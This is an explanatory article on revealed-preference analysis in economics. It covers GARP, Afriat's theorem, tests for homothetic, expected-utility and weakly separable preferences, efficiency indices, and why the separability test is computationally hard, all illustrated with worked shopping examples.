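# Revealed-preference and learning-based tests of whether choice data fit a class of preferences

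## What it means for choice data to fit a class of preferences

Revealed-preference analysis in economics infers what people want from what they buy. For example, an analyst might have the receipts from ten of one shopper's grocery trips, showing the prices, the amount spent and the basket bought each time. Prices differed from trip to trip, and the analyst wants to know whether one stable set of tastes could explain all ten baskets or whether some of the choices contradict each other. Often the analyst also wants to know whether tastes of a particular kind could explain them, because a forecast of how the shopper would react to a tax, or an estimate of how much a price rise hurts her, usually depends on assuming that her tastes are of that kind.

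A *bundle* is a list of quantities, one for each good. For example, (3, 2) is three loaves of bread and two wedges of cheese. A *budget* is the set of bundles that a shopper can afford. If a loaf costs $2, a wedge costs $5 and she has $20, then (3, 2) is in her budget because it costs $16, but (3, 3) is not because it costs $21. With a price vector p and an income I, the budget contains every bundle y with p · y ≤ I, where p · y is the cost of y. A *dataset* is a finite list of observations, each consisting of a price vector, an income and the bundle the shopper chose.

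A *preference* is a ranking of bundles that is complete, meaning that it compares any two bundles, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A *utility function* represents a preference by assigning higher numbers to better bundles, and only the order of the numbers matters. A *demand function* gives the chosen bundle x(p, I) for every price vector p and income I, but the analyst observes choices at only finitely many of these combinations.

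A preference *rationalizes* a dataset if, in every observation, the chosen bundle is at least as good as everything else in the budget. A demand function rationalizes a dataset if it returns the observed bundle at every observed budget.

Every dataset can be rationalized by at least one preference, because a person who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any choices (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). There is therefore nothing to test until the analyst rules some preferences out. Analysts usually assume at least that more is better. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) requires a little more: small changes in a bundle never cause abrupt changes in preference, more of any good is always better, and a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either.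 The condition on mixtures means that each budget has exactly one best bundle, so each preference gives one demand function.

### Special kinds of preference

A *preference class* is the set of preferences the analyst wants to test. It can be as wide as all utility maximizers (everyone whose choices come from a preference of the kind just described) or much narrower. Two of the narrower classes matter most here.

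Preferences are *homothetic* if multiplying two bundles by the same positive number never changes how they rank. For example, x is at least as good as y exactly when twice x is at least as good as twice y. At fixed prices, a person with such preferences spends the same share of her budget on each good whether she is rich or poor. A household that spends half of a small income on food but a fifth of a large one, at the same prices, does not have homothetic preferences.

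Preferences are *weakly separable* for a group of goods if the ranking of bundles within that group does not depend on what else is in the basket. Cinema and concert tickets form a separable group if a person's ranking of combinations of the two stays the same however much petrol she buys. Tea and orange juice probably don't form one for someone who takes milk in her tea, because she may prefer tea when there is milk in the basket and juice when there is none. Gauthier and colleagues call a preference weakly separable across two groups if it has a utility function of the form w(v₁(x₁), v₂(x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities in each group, v₁ and v₂ give each group its own score, and w combines the two scores. An economist who assumes weak separability can study how people divide their entertainment spending without collecting data on petrol.

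### Testing a dataset and testing a person

Asking whether choices fit a class of preferences can mean two things. The *dataset question* is whether some preference in the class could have produced the observed choices. The *person question* is whether the preferences of the person who made those choices belong to the class. The two questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

Take a shopper who needs four loaves of bread. She buys those before anything else, then splits the remaining money equally between more bread and cheese. Three of her trips look like this:

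| Trip | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Income | Loaves | Wedges of cheese | Share spent on bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $8 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | $16 | 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 3 | $1 | $2 | $8 | 6 | 1 | 75% |

This dataset is consistent with homothetic preferences, because a person who always spends three quarters of her money on bread, at any prices and any income, has homothetic preferences and would have bought exactly these baskets. The actual shopper's preferences are not homothetic. If she had $20 at the prices of the first trip, she would buy her four loaves, then spend $8 on more bread and $8 on cheese. She would end up with twelve loaves and eight wedges, having spent 60% of her money on bread instead of 75%. Under homothetic preferences, that share cannot change with income at fixed prices. The change doesn't show up in the three receipts only because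 her income on each trip happened to be eight times the price of bread.

The same thing can happen with the widest class, that of all utility maximizers who prefer more to less. Suppose a man has $20 to spend on each shopping trip and chooses between two wines, A and B, one priced at $20 and the other at $10. He always buys the more expensive one because he takes price as a sign of quality. If A is more expensive on all ten of his trips, he buys ten bottles of A, as would a man who simply likes A much better, so his choices fit the class even though he is not a utility maximizer. The data reveal this only if the prices swap and he buys B. He has then bought A when he could have had B with $10 left over, and B when he could have had A with $10 left over. A utility maximizer who prefers more to less would have to rank A above B and B above A to make both choices, which is impossible.

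If the receipts are accurate and no member of the class could have made the observed choices, the shopper is not a member, but if some member could have made them, she still may not be one. Gauthier and colleagues compare ten consistent grocery trips to a pass on a ten-question multiple-choice exam, which a student who guesses will sometimes get. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020) note in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* that more than one preference can rationalize the same observations, so even a restricted class may contain several candidates. Most of the literature on finite data tests whether the dataset fits the class. Malhotra (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, proposes testing the decision maker behind the dataset instead, which is a substantial change because it brings in probability.

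### The calculus and the algebraic tradition

Economists have tested preferences in two ways, which differ in the data they assume the analyst has. Hal Varian drew this contrast in 1983. As Malhotra quotes him, "The calculus approach assumes the entire demand function is available for analysis", whereas the algebraic approach uses only a finite number of observations.

The older approach uses calculus. According to *The Consumer*, a history of demand theory, Giovanni Antonelli became the first to pose the problem of deriving preferences from observed demand in 1886. In 1915 Eugen Slutsky gave conditions on the derivatives of demand, which measure how purchases respond to small changes in prices and income. In 1971 Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a demand function to come from a well-behaved utility function. All of this work assumes that the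 analyst knows what the person would buy at every budget. Kübler and colleagues observe that such results are of no use to an analyst who has only a finite list of purchases.

Paul Samuelson started the algebraic tradition in 1938 with what economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a shopper who buys x when she could have afforded y must not buy y on another day when she could have afforded x. Hendrik Houthakker extended the idea from pairs of bundles to longer chains in 1950. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite dataset is consistent with utility maximization exactly when it satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which forbids certain cycles among the chosen bundles. Varian turned this into a practical procedure in 1982, and *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour* (Varian, 1983) showed how to test homotheticity and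 several forms of separability as well.

An obvious way to use the calculus approach on real data is to estimate a demand function first, but this requires choosing a formula for it. Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (1990) describes the conventional econometric practice, which is to put the theory into a parametric form, estimate the parameters, and reject the theory if they differ significantly from the values that optimization implies. After a rejection, the analyst can't easily tell whether the theory or the formula was wrong. Varian's 1983 tests need no formula for demand or for utility, which is a large part of their appeal.

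In the algebraic tradition, each new class needs its own set of inequalities, and for some classes a computer may take impossibly long to check them. Weak separability is the standard example. Malhotra notes that it is simple to test when the demand function is known but computationally hard to test from a list of purchases. This contrast motivates the attempt to combine the two approaches. The attempt is possible because an analyst can learn a smooth demand function, to a stated accuracy, from purchases at enough randomly drawn budgets.

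### Size and power

A test takes in a dataset and either rejects the class or does not. Measuring how well a test answers the person question requires probabilities, so something has to be random. In the setup of Gauthier and colleagues, only the budgets are random, and the person's demand function is fixed. The analyst draws n budgets independently from some distribution and records what the person buys at each.

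The *size* of a test is the largest probability with which it rejects a person whose preferences are in the class:

Size(n) = the maximum, over all demand functions x in the class, of Pr(the test rejects | the person's demand is x).

(Strictly it is a supremum, since there may be no single worst case.) *Power* is the probability that the test rejects a given person whose preferences are outside the class:

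Power(n; g) = Pr(the test rejects | the person's demand is g), for one particular g outside the class.

A test's size is the maximum probability that it wrongly rejects, whichever member of the class generated the choices. Its power must be calculated for a specific alternative outside the class, and can be high for one alternative and negligible for another.

The test's power against an outsider such as the wine buyer depends on both the number of trips and the distribution of budgets. Suppose each wine is equally likely to be the more expensive one on any trip, and the test rejects whenever his purchases contradict each other. It fails to reject only if the same wine is more expensive every time, which over n trips has probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The power is therefore 50% with two trips, about 94% with five and 99.8% with ten. If B instead has only a 1 in 20 chance of being the more expensive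 wine on each trip, the chance that it is never more expensive in ten trips is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the power drops to about 40%.

An *exact test* rejects a dataset if and only if no member of the class rationalizes it. It never rejects a member, so its size is zero. It also has the greatest power of any test of size zero, because it rejects every dataset that such a test could reject without risking the rejection of a member. Size zero alone doesn't make a test useful, since a test that accepts everything also has size zero but has no power. To get more power, or to avoid a computation that is too slow, one has to accept some chance of rejecting a member.

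There is no agreement on which kind of consumer outside the class to use when calculating a test's power. In 1987, Stephen Bronars used an imaginary consumer who chooses uniformly at random from the bundles that exhaust the budget. This benchmark is clear, but hardly anyone shops that way. A test that detects random shoppers may still miss a person whose behavior departs from the class in a small and systematic way.

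### Polynomial time and NP-completeness

A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If the steps grow as the cube of the number of observations, doubling the observations multiplies the work by eight, which is usually manageable for a computer. A procedure that tries every way of sorting n observations into two groups takes exponential time. It has to check about a thousand cases for ten observations, a million for twenty and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

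Sometimes a better method avoids an exponential search. The obvious way to run one revealed-preference test on survey answers is to check 2ⁿ patterns, where n is the number of survey rounds. In *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, He and Hu (2026) proved that at most 2(m + 1)n of these patterns matter, where m is the number of questions. With three questions and twenty rounds, that means checking at most 160 patterns instead of 1,048,576.

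For other problems no one has found such a shortcut. The class *NP* consists of the yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. For example, finding a workable school timetable can be very hard, but checking whether a finished one puts any teacher in two rooms at once takes little time. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is among the hardest in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this since the question was posed in 1971 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

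He and Hu note that, among revealed-preference tests, the test for GARP runs in polynomial time, while the test for separability is NP-complete. NP-completeness describes how the work grows in the worst case as datasets get larger, so a small dataset, such as one shopper's ten receipts, may still be quick to test.

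## Running the revealed-preference test on a set of budgets

The exact test for utility maximization collects every comparison that a set of purchases implies and checks whether any of them contradict one another. For example, suppose a shopper takes $2 to a fruit stall on each of three days and spends it all.

| Day | Apples, per kilo | Pears, per kilo | Plums, per kilo | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
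| 1 | $2 | $1 | $4 | 1 kilo of apples |
| 2 | $4 | $2 | $1 | 1 kilo of pears |
| 3 | $1 | $4 | $2 | 1 kilo of plums |

The price vectors are (2, 1, 4), (4, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 2), and the chosen bundles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

### From receipts to a cycle

1. **Work out what every bundle would have cost on every day.** With n observations this gives an n × n table, in which row i and column j hold pⁱ · xʲ, the cost of bundle j at the prices of observation i. Each bundle here is a kilo of one fruit, so the cost table is the same as the price table. The diagonal holds what she actually spent, which is $2 every day.

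2. **Mark the direct comparisons.** If bundle j would have cost no more than bundle i on the day she bought i, she has *directly revealed* that i is at least as good as j. If j would have cost strictly less, the comparison is strict, because she could have bought j and had money left for more of everything. On day 1 pears cost only $1, so she revealed that she strictly prefers apples to pears. On day 2 she revealed the same for pears over plums, and on day 3 for plums over apples. The remaining entries are all $4, which she couldn't afford, so they imply nothing.

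3. **Follow the chains.** If i beats k and k beats j, mark that i beats j as well, and continue until there is nothing left to add. Mathematicians call the result the *transitive closure*. Apples beat pears and pears beat plums, so apples beat plums. By the same reasoning pears beat apples and plums beat pears. Every fruit now beats every other.

4. **Look for a chain that runs into a strict comparison going the other way.** Apples beat plums through the chain, but on day 3 she bought plums when apples would have cost half as much. The test rejects.

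A utility function that explained these purchases would have to give apples a higher number than pears, pears higher than plums, and plums higher than apples, which is impossible. GARP rules out such cycles. A dataset satisfies GARP if it contains no sequence of observations in which each bundle is directly revealed at least as good as the next and the last is directly revealed strictly better than the first.

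The procedure is fast. Filling in the cost table takes n² calculations. Warshall's algorithm, the usual way to follow the chains, takes each observation in turn and checks whether it links any two others, which makes about n³ checks, or 125,000 for fifty observations. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma gave a method that needs only about n² steps. It sorts the observations into groups within which chains lead from every bundle to every other. GARP fails exactly when some strict comparison joins two bundles in the same group, as happens with the fruit, where all three bundles form one group. They also proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as n log n for any method, which limits further improvement.

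### When checking pairs is enough

The shopper bought apples when she could have afforded pears, but she could not afford apples when she bought pears. The other two pairs of days follow the same pattern, so no two days conflict. Her purchases satisfy the weak axiom, which restricts only pairs of observations, but they fail GARP because the three choices together form a cycle.

An analyst who checks only pairs tests a weaker theory, in which the shopper can compare any two bundles but her comparisons need not be transitive. She might prefer apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) formalizes this theory with preference functions, which assign a number to each pair of bundles rather than to each bundle.

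With only two goods, though, checking pairs is enough. Dziewulski and colleagues credit this result to Rose, who published it in 1958. The proof for cycles of three is short. Suppose that bundle 1 strictly beats bundle 2, which strictly beats bundle 3, which strictly beats bundle 1, and that no pair conflicts. Scale the prices so that each budget is $1. With two goods, the three price vectors can be ordered by the price of the first good relative to the second, and the middle vector is a weighted sum of the outer two. The cycle can start at any bundle, so call the middle vector p² and write p² = a p¹ + b p³, with neither weight negative.

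Bundle 1 costs $1 at p¹ and less than $1 at p³, so it costs at most a + b dollars at p². But it must cost more than $1 at p², or bundles 1 and 2 would conflict, so a + b is greater than 1. Bundle 3 costs $1 at p³ and must cost more than $1 at p¹, or bundles 1 and 3 would conflict. It therefore costs at least a + b dollars at p², which is more than $1. But bundle 2 beats bundle 3, so bundle 3 was affordable at p². This contradiction shows that no such cycle exists.

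The argument fails with three goods because price vectors no longer lie along a line. In the fruit example, none of the three price vectors is a weighted sum of the other two. Even with more than two goods, though, chains do not always matter. *Transitivity of preferences* gives a condition on price vectors, taken three at a time, under which checking pairs is still enough. An analyst can check this condition before looking at any choices.

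The *strong axiom* is slightly stricter than GARP because it forbids cycles among different bundles even when every comparison in the cycle is a tie. Suppose apples and pears both cost $1, and a shopper with $2 buys two apples one day and two pears the next. GARP allows this, since she may be indifferent between the two bundles, but the strong axiom does not, because a person with exactly one best bundle in each budget would have bought the same thing both times. The strong axiom is therefore the right test for the kind of preferences Gauthier and colleagues assume. Real prices rarely produce exact ties, so the two axioms nearly always give the same result.

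### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes an increasing utility function satisfies GARP, for the reason the fruit example gives. The surprising part of Afriat's theorem is the converse. As Dziewulski and colleagues state it, the following are equivalent for any finite dataset with observations 1 to T:

- Some preference rationalizes the dataset under which, however close one looks to any bundle, there is always a better one nearby.
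- The dataset satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers u¹, …, uᵀ and positive numbers λ¹, …, λᵀ such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ · (xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of observations s and t.
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the dataset.

The inequalities in the third statement are the *Afriat inequalities*. Here uᵗ is the utility of the bundle chosen in observation t, and λᵗ is the extra utility that another dollar would have brought. Each inequality puts an upper limit on the utility of a bundle s, based on its cost at the prices of observation t. If bundle s would have cost $3 more than bundle t, its utility can be at most 3λᵗ higher. If it would have cost $3 less, its utility must be at least 3λᵗ lower.

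These inequalities are linear in the unknowns because the prices and bundles are data, so each pᵗ · (xˢ − xᵗ) is a known number. Standard linear-programming software can therefore find a solution or establish that there is none. To ensure that every λ is positive, the software can require each to be at least 1, since multiplying every unknown in a solution by the same positive number gives another solution. Fifty observations give 2,450 inequalities in 100 unknowns.

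For the fruit purchases, the three inequalities from the cycle are u² ≤ u¹ − λ¹, u³ ≤ u² − λ² and u¹ ≤ u³ − λ³. Adding them and cancelling the utilities leaves 0 ≤ −(λ¹ + λ² + λ³), which is impossible when every λ is positive, so the three inequalities can't all hold.

A dataset that passes shows how a solution becomes a utility function. Another shopper also spends $2 on each of two days. On day 1 rice costs $2 a kilo and lentils cost $1, and she buys a kilo of rice. On day 2 rice costs $3 and lentils cost $2, and she buys a kilo of lentils. She revealed on day 1 that she prefers the rice, but on day 2 she couldn't afford it, so there is no cycle and GARP holds. The Afriat inequalities are

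u² ≤ u¹ − λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² + λ².

The theorem's proof finds a solution by working down from the best bundles. No bundle is revealed preferred to the rice, so we set u¹ = 0 and λ¹ = 1. The lentils then get the highest utility that the first inequality allows, u² = −1. The second inequality requires λ² to be at least 1, so we can set λ² = 1.

Each observation now supplies a linear formula, uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ · (x − xᵗ), which puts a ceiling on the utility of any bundle x. Taking the lowest ceiling at each bundle gives a utility function. With r kilos of rice and l kilos of lentils, it is

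U(r, l) = min{2r + l − 2, 3r + 2l − 3}.

The kilo of rice gets a utility of 0. Any bundle she could afford on day 1 has 2r + l ≤ 2, so its utility is at most 0 and she could not have done better. The kilo of lentils gets −1. Any bundle she could afford on day 2 has 3r + 2l ≤ 2, so its utility is at most −1. The function therefore rationalizes both purchases.

The minimum of several linear functions is always concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles gets at least the weighted average of their utilities. So if any preference of the kind in the first statement can explain a finite set of purchases, a concave utility function can explain them too. For example, consider someone whose utility from a liters of red wine and b liters of white is a² + b², which isn't concave. He would rather have two liters of one wine than a liter of each, and he always spends everything on whichever wine is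 cheaper. Someone with the concave utility a + b would do the same, so no one could tell the two apart from a list of their purchases on ordinary budgets.

The result depends on the data being of this kind. Philip Reny constructed an infinite dataset in 2015 that satisfies GARP but that no increasing concave utility function can explain. Concavity can also become testable when the price of a good changes with the quantity bought. And if goods come only in whole units, a utility maximizer may violate GARP. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a person with utility x₁ + x₂ has 3 to spend on each occasion. She buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). The other good was cheaper each time, but she could afford only one unit of either, so she had no reason to save the money. The problem disappears if she can spend the change on something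 divisible that she values.

Assuming smoothness also adds almost no restrictions on the data. Any finite dataset that satisfies the strong axiom fits a strictly concave utility function whose demand function is infinitely differentiable. Requiring the utility function itself to be differentiable is slightly more restrictive. If a person buys the same bundle, with some of every good in it, at two different relative prices, any utility function that explains both purchases must have a kink at that bundle.

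Choosing λ² = 2 in the rice example would have given a different utility function that explains the same purchases. De Pascale and Pegon (2026) therefore warn in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* that the word "revealed" is misleading here.

### Homothetic preferences

Narrower classes of preferences add conditions, and several of these classes are still easy to test. Homotheticity, for example, adds a condition that can reject data on which GARP could never fail.

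Everything the second shopper could have bought on day 2 was also within her budget on day 1. If she spends all her money, two budgets like this cannot produce a violation of GARP, because she can never afford the day 1 bundle on day 2. Her choices can still rule out homothetic preferences. On day 1 she bought a kilo of rice when she could have bought two kilos of lentils, so one kilo of rice is at least as good to her as two kilos of lentils. On day 2 she bought a kilo of lentils when her $2 would have paid for two thirds of a kilo of rice, so one kilo of lentils is at least as good as two thirds of a kilo of rice. If her preferences are homothetic, doubling both quantities preserves the ranking, so two kilos of lentils are at least as good as one and a third kilos of rice. Then one kilo of rice is at least as good as one and a third kilos, which contradicts the assumption that she prefers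 more to less.

Varian turned this reasoning into a condition on cycles. For each step from observation i to observation j, divide what bundle j would have cost at the prices of i by what the shopper actually spent in i. The data are consistent with homothetic preferences exactly when the product of these ratios around every cycle is at least 1:

(pⁱ · xʲ / pⁱ · xⁱ) × (pʲ · xᵏ / pʲ · xʲ) × … × (pᵐ · xⁱ / pᵐ · xᵐ) ≥ 1.

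In the example, the lentils would have cost $1 on a day when she spent $2, and the rice would have cost $3 on a day when she spent $2. The product of these ratios of cost to spending is 1/2 × 3/2 = 0.75, which is below 1, so the test rejects homotheticity.

The condition implies GARP, because a cycle that violates GARP has no ratio above 1 and at least one below it, so its product is also below 1. In the Afriat inequalities, homotheticity requires that λᵗ = uᵗ / (pᵗ · xᵗ), which removes half of the unknowns and leaves the inequalities linear in the rest. The analyst can avoid multiplying out every cycle by taking logarithms, which turns the products into sums. A shortest-path algorithm can then detect a cycle with a negative sum in about n³ steps.

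Economists often assume homothetic preferences, particularly in work on international trade. Heufer and Hjertstrand (2015), in *Homothetic Efficiency and Test Power*, complain that economists rarely test the assumption and often don't even discuss it. Real data frequently violate the exact condition, but Manser and McDonald (1988) found that American consumption of 101 commodities from 1959 to 1985 was consistent with homothetic preferences.

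### Expected utility

The same approach works for choices under risk if a "good" is a payment made in only one state of the world. Suppose a heads ticket pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and a tails ticket pays $10 if it lands tails. A heads ticket costs $2, a tails ticket costs $1, and a man with $2 buys one heads ticket. He could have bought two tails tickets, which would have given him the same chance of winning twice as much. A single observation can't violate GARP, but no one who maximizes expected utility and prefers more money to less would make this choice.

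A person maximizes expected utility if she ranks bundles by π₁u(x₁) + … + π_S u(x_S), where π_s is the probability of state s, x_s is what she receives in it, and the function u is the same in every state. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, derived a test for the case in which the probabilities are known and the person is risk-averse, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The test divides the price for state s in observation i by the probability of that state to get an adjusted price ρⁱ_s. The purchases fit expected utility exactly when each observation i can be assigned a positive number λⁱ such that λⁱρⁱ_s < λʲρʲ_s′ whenever she receives more in state s of observation i than in state s′ of observation j. This condition works because, at the best bundle, the extra utility from another dollar in a state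 equals λ times that state's adjusted price, and extra utility must be lower where she already receives more.

They then eliminated the λs, just as GARP eliminates the unknowns from Afriat's inequalities. For each ordered pair of observations i and j, they took the largest ratio of the adjusted price in i to the adjusted price in j among all cases where she receives more in some state of i than in some state of j. The product of these ratios must be below 1 around every cycle. For a single observation, this means she must buy less of whatever has the higher adjusted price.

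Requiring u to be concave now affects which choices pass the test, because the same u must apply in every state and some choices fit expected utility only if u is convex over some range. In 2020 Polisson, Quah and Renou published a test that doesn't assume risk aversion. It still involves solving a finite set of linear inequalities, whose unknowns are the values of u at finitely many payments. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to an experiment that also shows how real people do on the GARP test.

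### When the data fail

In the experiment, published in 2014, Ahn and co-authors gave 154 people fifty budgets each. In each round, the participant divided a budget among three accounts, each of which paid out in only one of three possible states. Participants knew that one state had a probability of one third, and that the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. A computer drew the prices at random, independently for each round and participant. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid the participant according to their choice in that round.

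Only 20 of the 154 participants (13.0%) satisfied GARP, and none satisfied expected utility with the three states treated as equally likely. This is partly because the fifty budgets cross one another in many places, which creates many opportunities for a contradiction. An exact test also makes no allowance for small mistakes, so a participant who slips once in fifty rounds fails, as does one who chooses at random.

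Analysts therefore want to know how badly a dataset fails. The most common measure is *Afriat's efficiency index*, also called the critical cost-efficiency index. It weakens the test by counting a comparison only when the rejected bundle was cheaper by a large enough margin. At efficiency level e, bundle i is revealed at least as good as bundle j only if j would have cost at most e times what the person spent on i, and the comparison is strict only if j would have cost less than that. Setting e = 1 gives GARP. The index is the highest e (formally, the supremum) at which no forbidden cycle remains.

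In the fruit example, each step of the cycle compares a $2 purchase with a bundle that would have cost $1. At any level e above 0.5, $1 is less than e × $2, so all three comparisons remain strict and the cycle still violates GARP. At exactly 0.5 the comparisons become ties, and a cycle made only of ties does not violate GARP, so the index is 0.5.

Economists read this index as a measure of wasted money. An index of 0.5 means that the inconsistencies could have cost the shopper up to half of her budget, in the sense that a consistent person might have done as well on half the money. The figure depends on the easiest way to break the cycle. If apples had cost $1.96 on day 3 instead of $1, her choices would still have formed a cycle, but the index would be 0.98, because ignoring a saving of four cents on that day would break it. When there are several cycles, the one hardest to break sets the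 index. A single costly mistake can therefore lower the score of someone who otherwise chose consistently, and the analyst can't tell from the index which purchase was responsible. Varian proposed a separate efficiency number for each observation to deal with this.

The index is easy to compute. Analysts usually guess a value of e, run the GARP test at that level, and raise or lower e depending on the result. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, give an algorithm that finds the exact value in polynomial time. An alternative measure, the largest number of observations that are consistent with one another, is much harder to compute.

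By this measure, the participants look far more consistent than the 13% pass rate suggests. The median participant had an index of about 0.96, which means a potential waste of under 4% of the budget. At the 95th percentile, the potential waste was about 16%. Counting violations is much less useful, because a few conflicting purchases can combine into an enormous number of cycles. The median participant had 10 cycles, while the count at the 95th percentile was about 9 million.

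Pairs of choices accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency, even though there were three goods. Every participant who violated GARP also violated the weak axiom, so nobody produced a dataset like the fruit shopper's, with a cycle but no conflicting pair. But chains can matter a lot when analysts pool the purchases of different people. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, studied the groceries of 480 American households over 26 months. When he sampled purchases from two households at a time, one utility function could explain both with an average probability of 0.99. Yet when he sorted all the households into groups whose combined purchases had to satisfy GARP, two households ended up in the same group only 37% of the time.

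Analysts can compute an efficiency index for narrower classes by shrinking the budgets in the same way. The rice and lentils data have an index of 1 for utility maximization. For homotheticity, analysts divide each ratio in the cycle by e, so the condition becomes 0.75 / e² ≥ 1, and the index is the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87. In the experiment, only 28.6% of participants scored above 0.9 for expected utility. Dembo and colleagues compared these results with those of 168 people who faced the same kind of budgets but knew that all three states were equally likely. They found no significant difference in scores for either utility maximization or expected utility, so not knowing the probabilities does not seem to have made people less consistent.

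Deciding how high an index has to be before accepting the class is harder. Some researchers treat 0.95 as good enough, but Heufer and Hjertstrand point out that on some sets of budgets this much tolerance leaves the test with almost no power. The cutoff also doesn't come with an error rate. Because the index measures money, the analyst needs some account of how people make mistakes to calculate how often a person whose preferences are in the class would score below 0.95. In 2023, Cherchye and co-authors addressed part of this problem with a statistical test whose null hypothesis is random behavior. Under this test, the analyst concludes that a consumer is approximately maximizing utility only if her choices are noticeably more consistent than random ones.

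## Preference classes for which the exact test is computationally hard

Homotheticity and expected utility add conditions to GARP, but these can still be checked quickly. Weak separability is much harder to check. Its exact test can be written in two lines of algebra, but no known method runs it in a reasonable time on every large dataset.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a shopper's ranking of cinema and concert tickets is independent of how much petrol she buys. Petrol costs $1 a liter on all four days below.

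| Day | Cinema ticket | Concert ticket | She buys | She spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $8 | 1 cinema ticket, 10 liters | $14 |
| 2 | $8 | $2 | 13 liters | $13 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | 1 concert ticket, 20 liters | $24 |
| 4 | $2 | $8 | 23 liters | $23 |

These purchases satisfy GARP. Each bundle is revealed preferred to every later one in the order day 3, day 4, day 1, day 2, and no comparison contradicts this order. Her ticket purchases alone also satisfy GARP. On days 1 and 3 she spent $4 on one kind of ticket when the other kind cost $8, so neither purchase shows which kind she prefers.

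Even so, no weakly separable preference can explain her choices on the four days. On day 1 she could have bought 13 liters and no ticket for $13, so she prefers a cinema ticket with 10 liters to 13 liters alone. On day 2 she bought 13 liters when a concert ticket with 10 liters would have cost $12. So with 10 liters of petrol she prefers the cinema to the concert. By the same reasoning, days 3 and 4 show that with 20 liters she prefers the concert, perhaps because the concert hall is out of town.

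### Varian's conditions

Let yᵗ be the part of bundle t that belongs to the group (here, the tickets) and zᵗ the rest, with prices qᵗ and rᵗ. A weakly separable utility function then has the form w(v(y), z), where v is the group's score. Varian showed that a dataset fits such a utility function, with v and w both concave, exactly when there are numbers uᵗ and vᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ and μᵗ such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

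vˢ ≤ vᵗ + μᵗ qᵗ · (yˢ − yᵗ)

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ rᵗ · (zˢ − zᵗ) + (λᵗ/μᵗ)(vˢ − vᵗ).

The first line contains the Afriat inequalities for the tickets alone. μᵗ is the extra score from another dollar spent on tickets, so a point of score cost 1/μᵗ dollars. The second line contains the Afriat inequalities for an imaginary dataset in which the whole group is a single good, with quantity vᵗ and price 1/μᵗ. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, derive the ratio λᵗ/μᵗ from the conditions for a best bundle. At such a bundle, another dollar adds λᵗ to utility wherever she spends it. A dollar spent on tickets buys μᵗ points of score, so each point must add λᵗ/μᵗ to utility.

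The difficulty is that the ratio λᵗ/μᵗ in the second line above multiplies vˢ − vᵗ, which is also unknown, and linear programming can't handle products of unknowns. In the ordinary Afriat inequalities, each λᵗ multiplies a number the analyst can calculate from the receipts. For example, suppose "no ticket" has a score of zero. Whether the shopper could have afforded the day 1 bundle on day 2 then depends on whether 10 + v¹/μ² is at most 13 (the superscripts number the days), and the receipts show neither v¹ nor μ².

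The product disappears if preferences are *additively* separable, meaning that utility is the group's score plus a score for everything else. Each point of the group's score then adds one unit of utility, so λᵗ equals μᵗ and the system is linear, which makes this narrower class easier to test.

*A Test for Weakly Separable Preferences* (Quah, 2014) gives a test with no unknown numbers. The analyst picks a ranking of the group bundles that appear in the data. Under that ranking, a purchase counts as preferred to another observed bundle if the shopper could have afforded some combination of observed parts that was at least as good as that bundle, part by part. The data fit weak separability exactly when some ranking leads to no contradiction.

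The example has two possible rankings to try. If a concert ticket ranks at least as high as a cinema ticket, the day 2 purchase beats the day 1 purchase, because a concert ticket and 10 liters would have cost only $12. This conflicts with the day 1 purchase already beating the day 2 purchase. If a cinema ticket ranks at least as high as a concert ticket, days 3 and 4 conflict in the same way. Both rankings fail, so the test rejects.

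Checking one ranking takes little time, but ten different bundles have 3.6 million possible rankings, even without ties, and twenty have more than 10¹⁸.

Quah's test also covers a slightly wider class than Varian's because it doesn't require the utility function to be concave. Requiring concavity rules out no datasets under ordinary utility maximization, but it does rule out some when the utility function must also be separable. Quah constructs a dataset that a separable utility function and a concave one can each explain, but that no function with both properties can.

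### Turning logic puzzles into shopping data

Echenique (2014), in *Testing for Separability Is Hard*, proved that testing for weak separability is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time alternative to trying all the rankings is very unlikely to exist. His proof turns any puzzle of a certain kind into a list of purchases that fits weak separability exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

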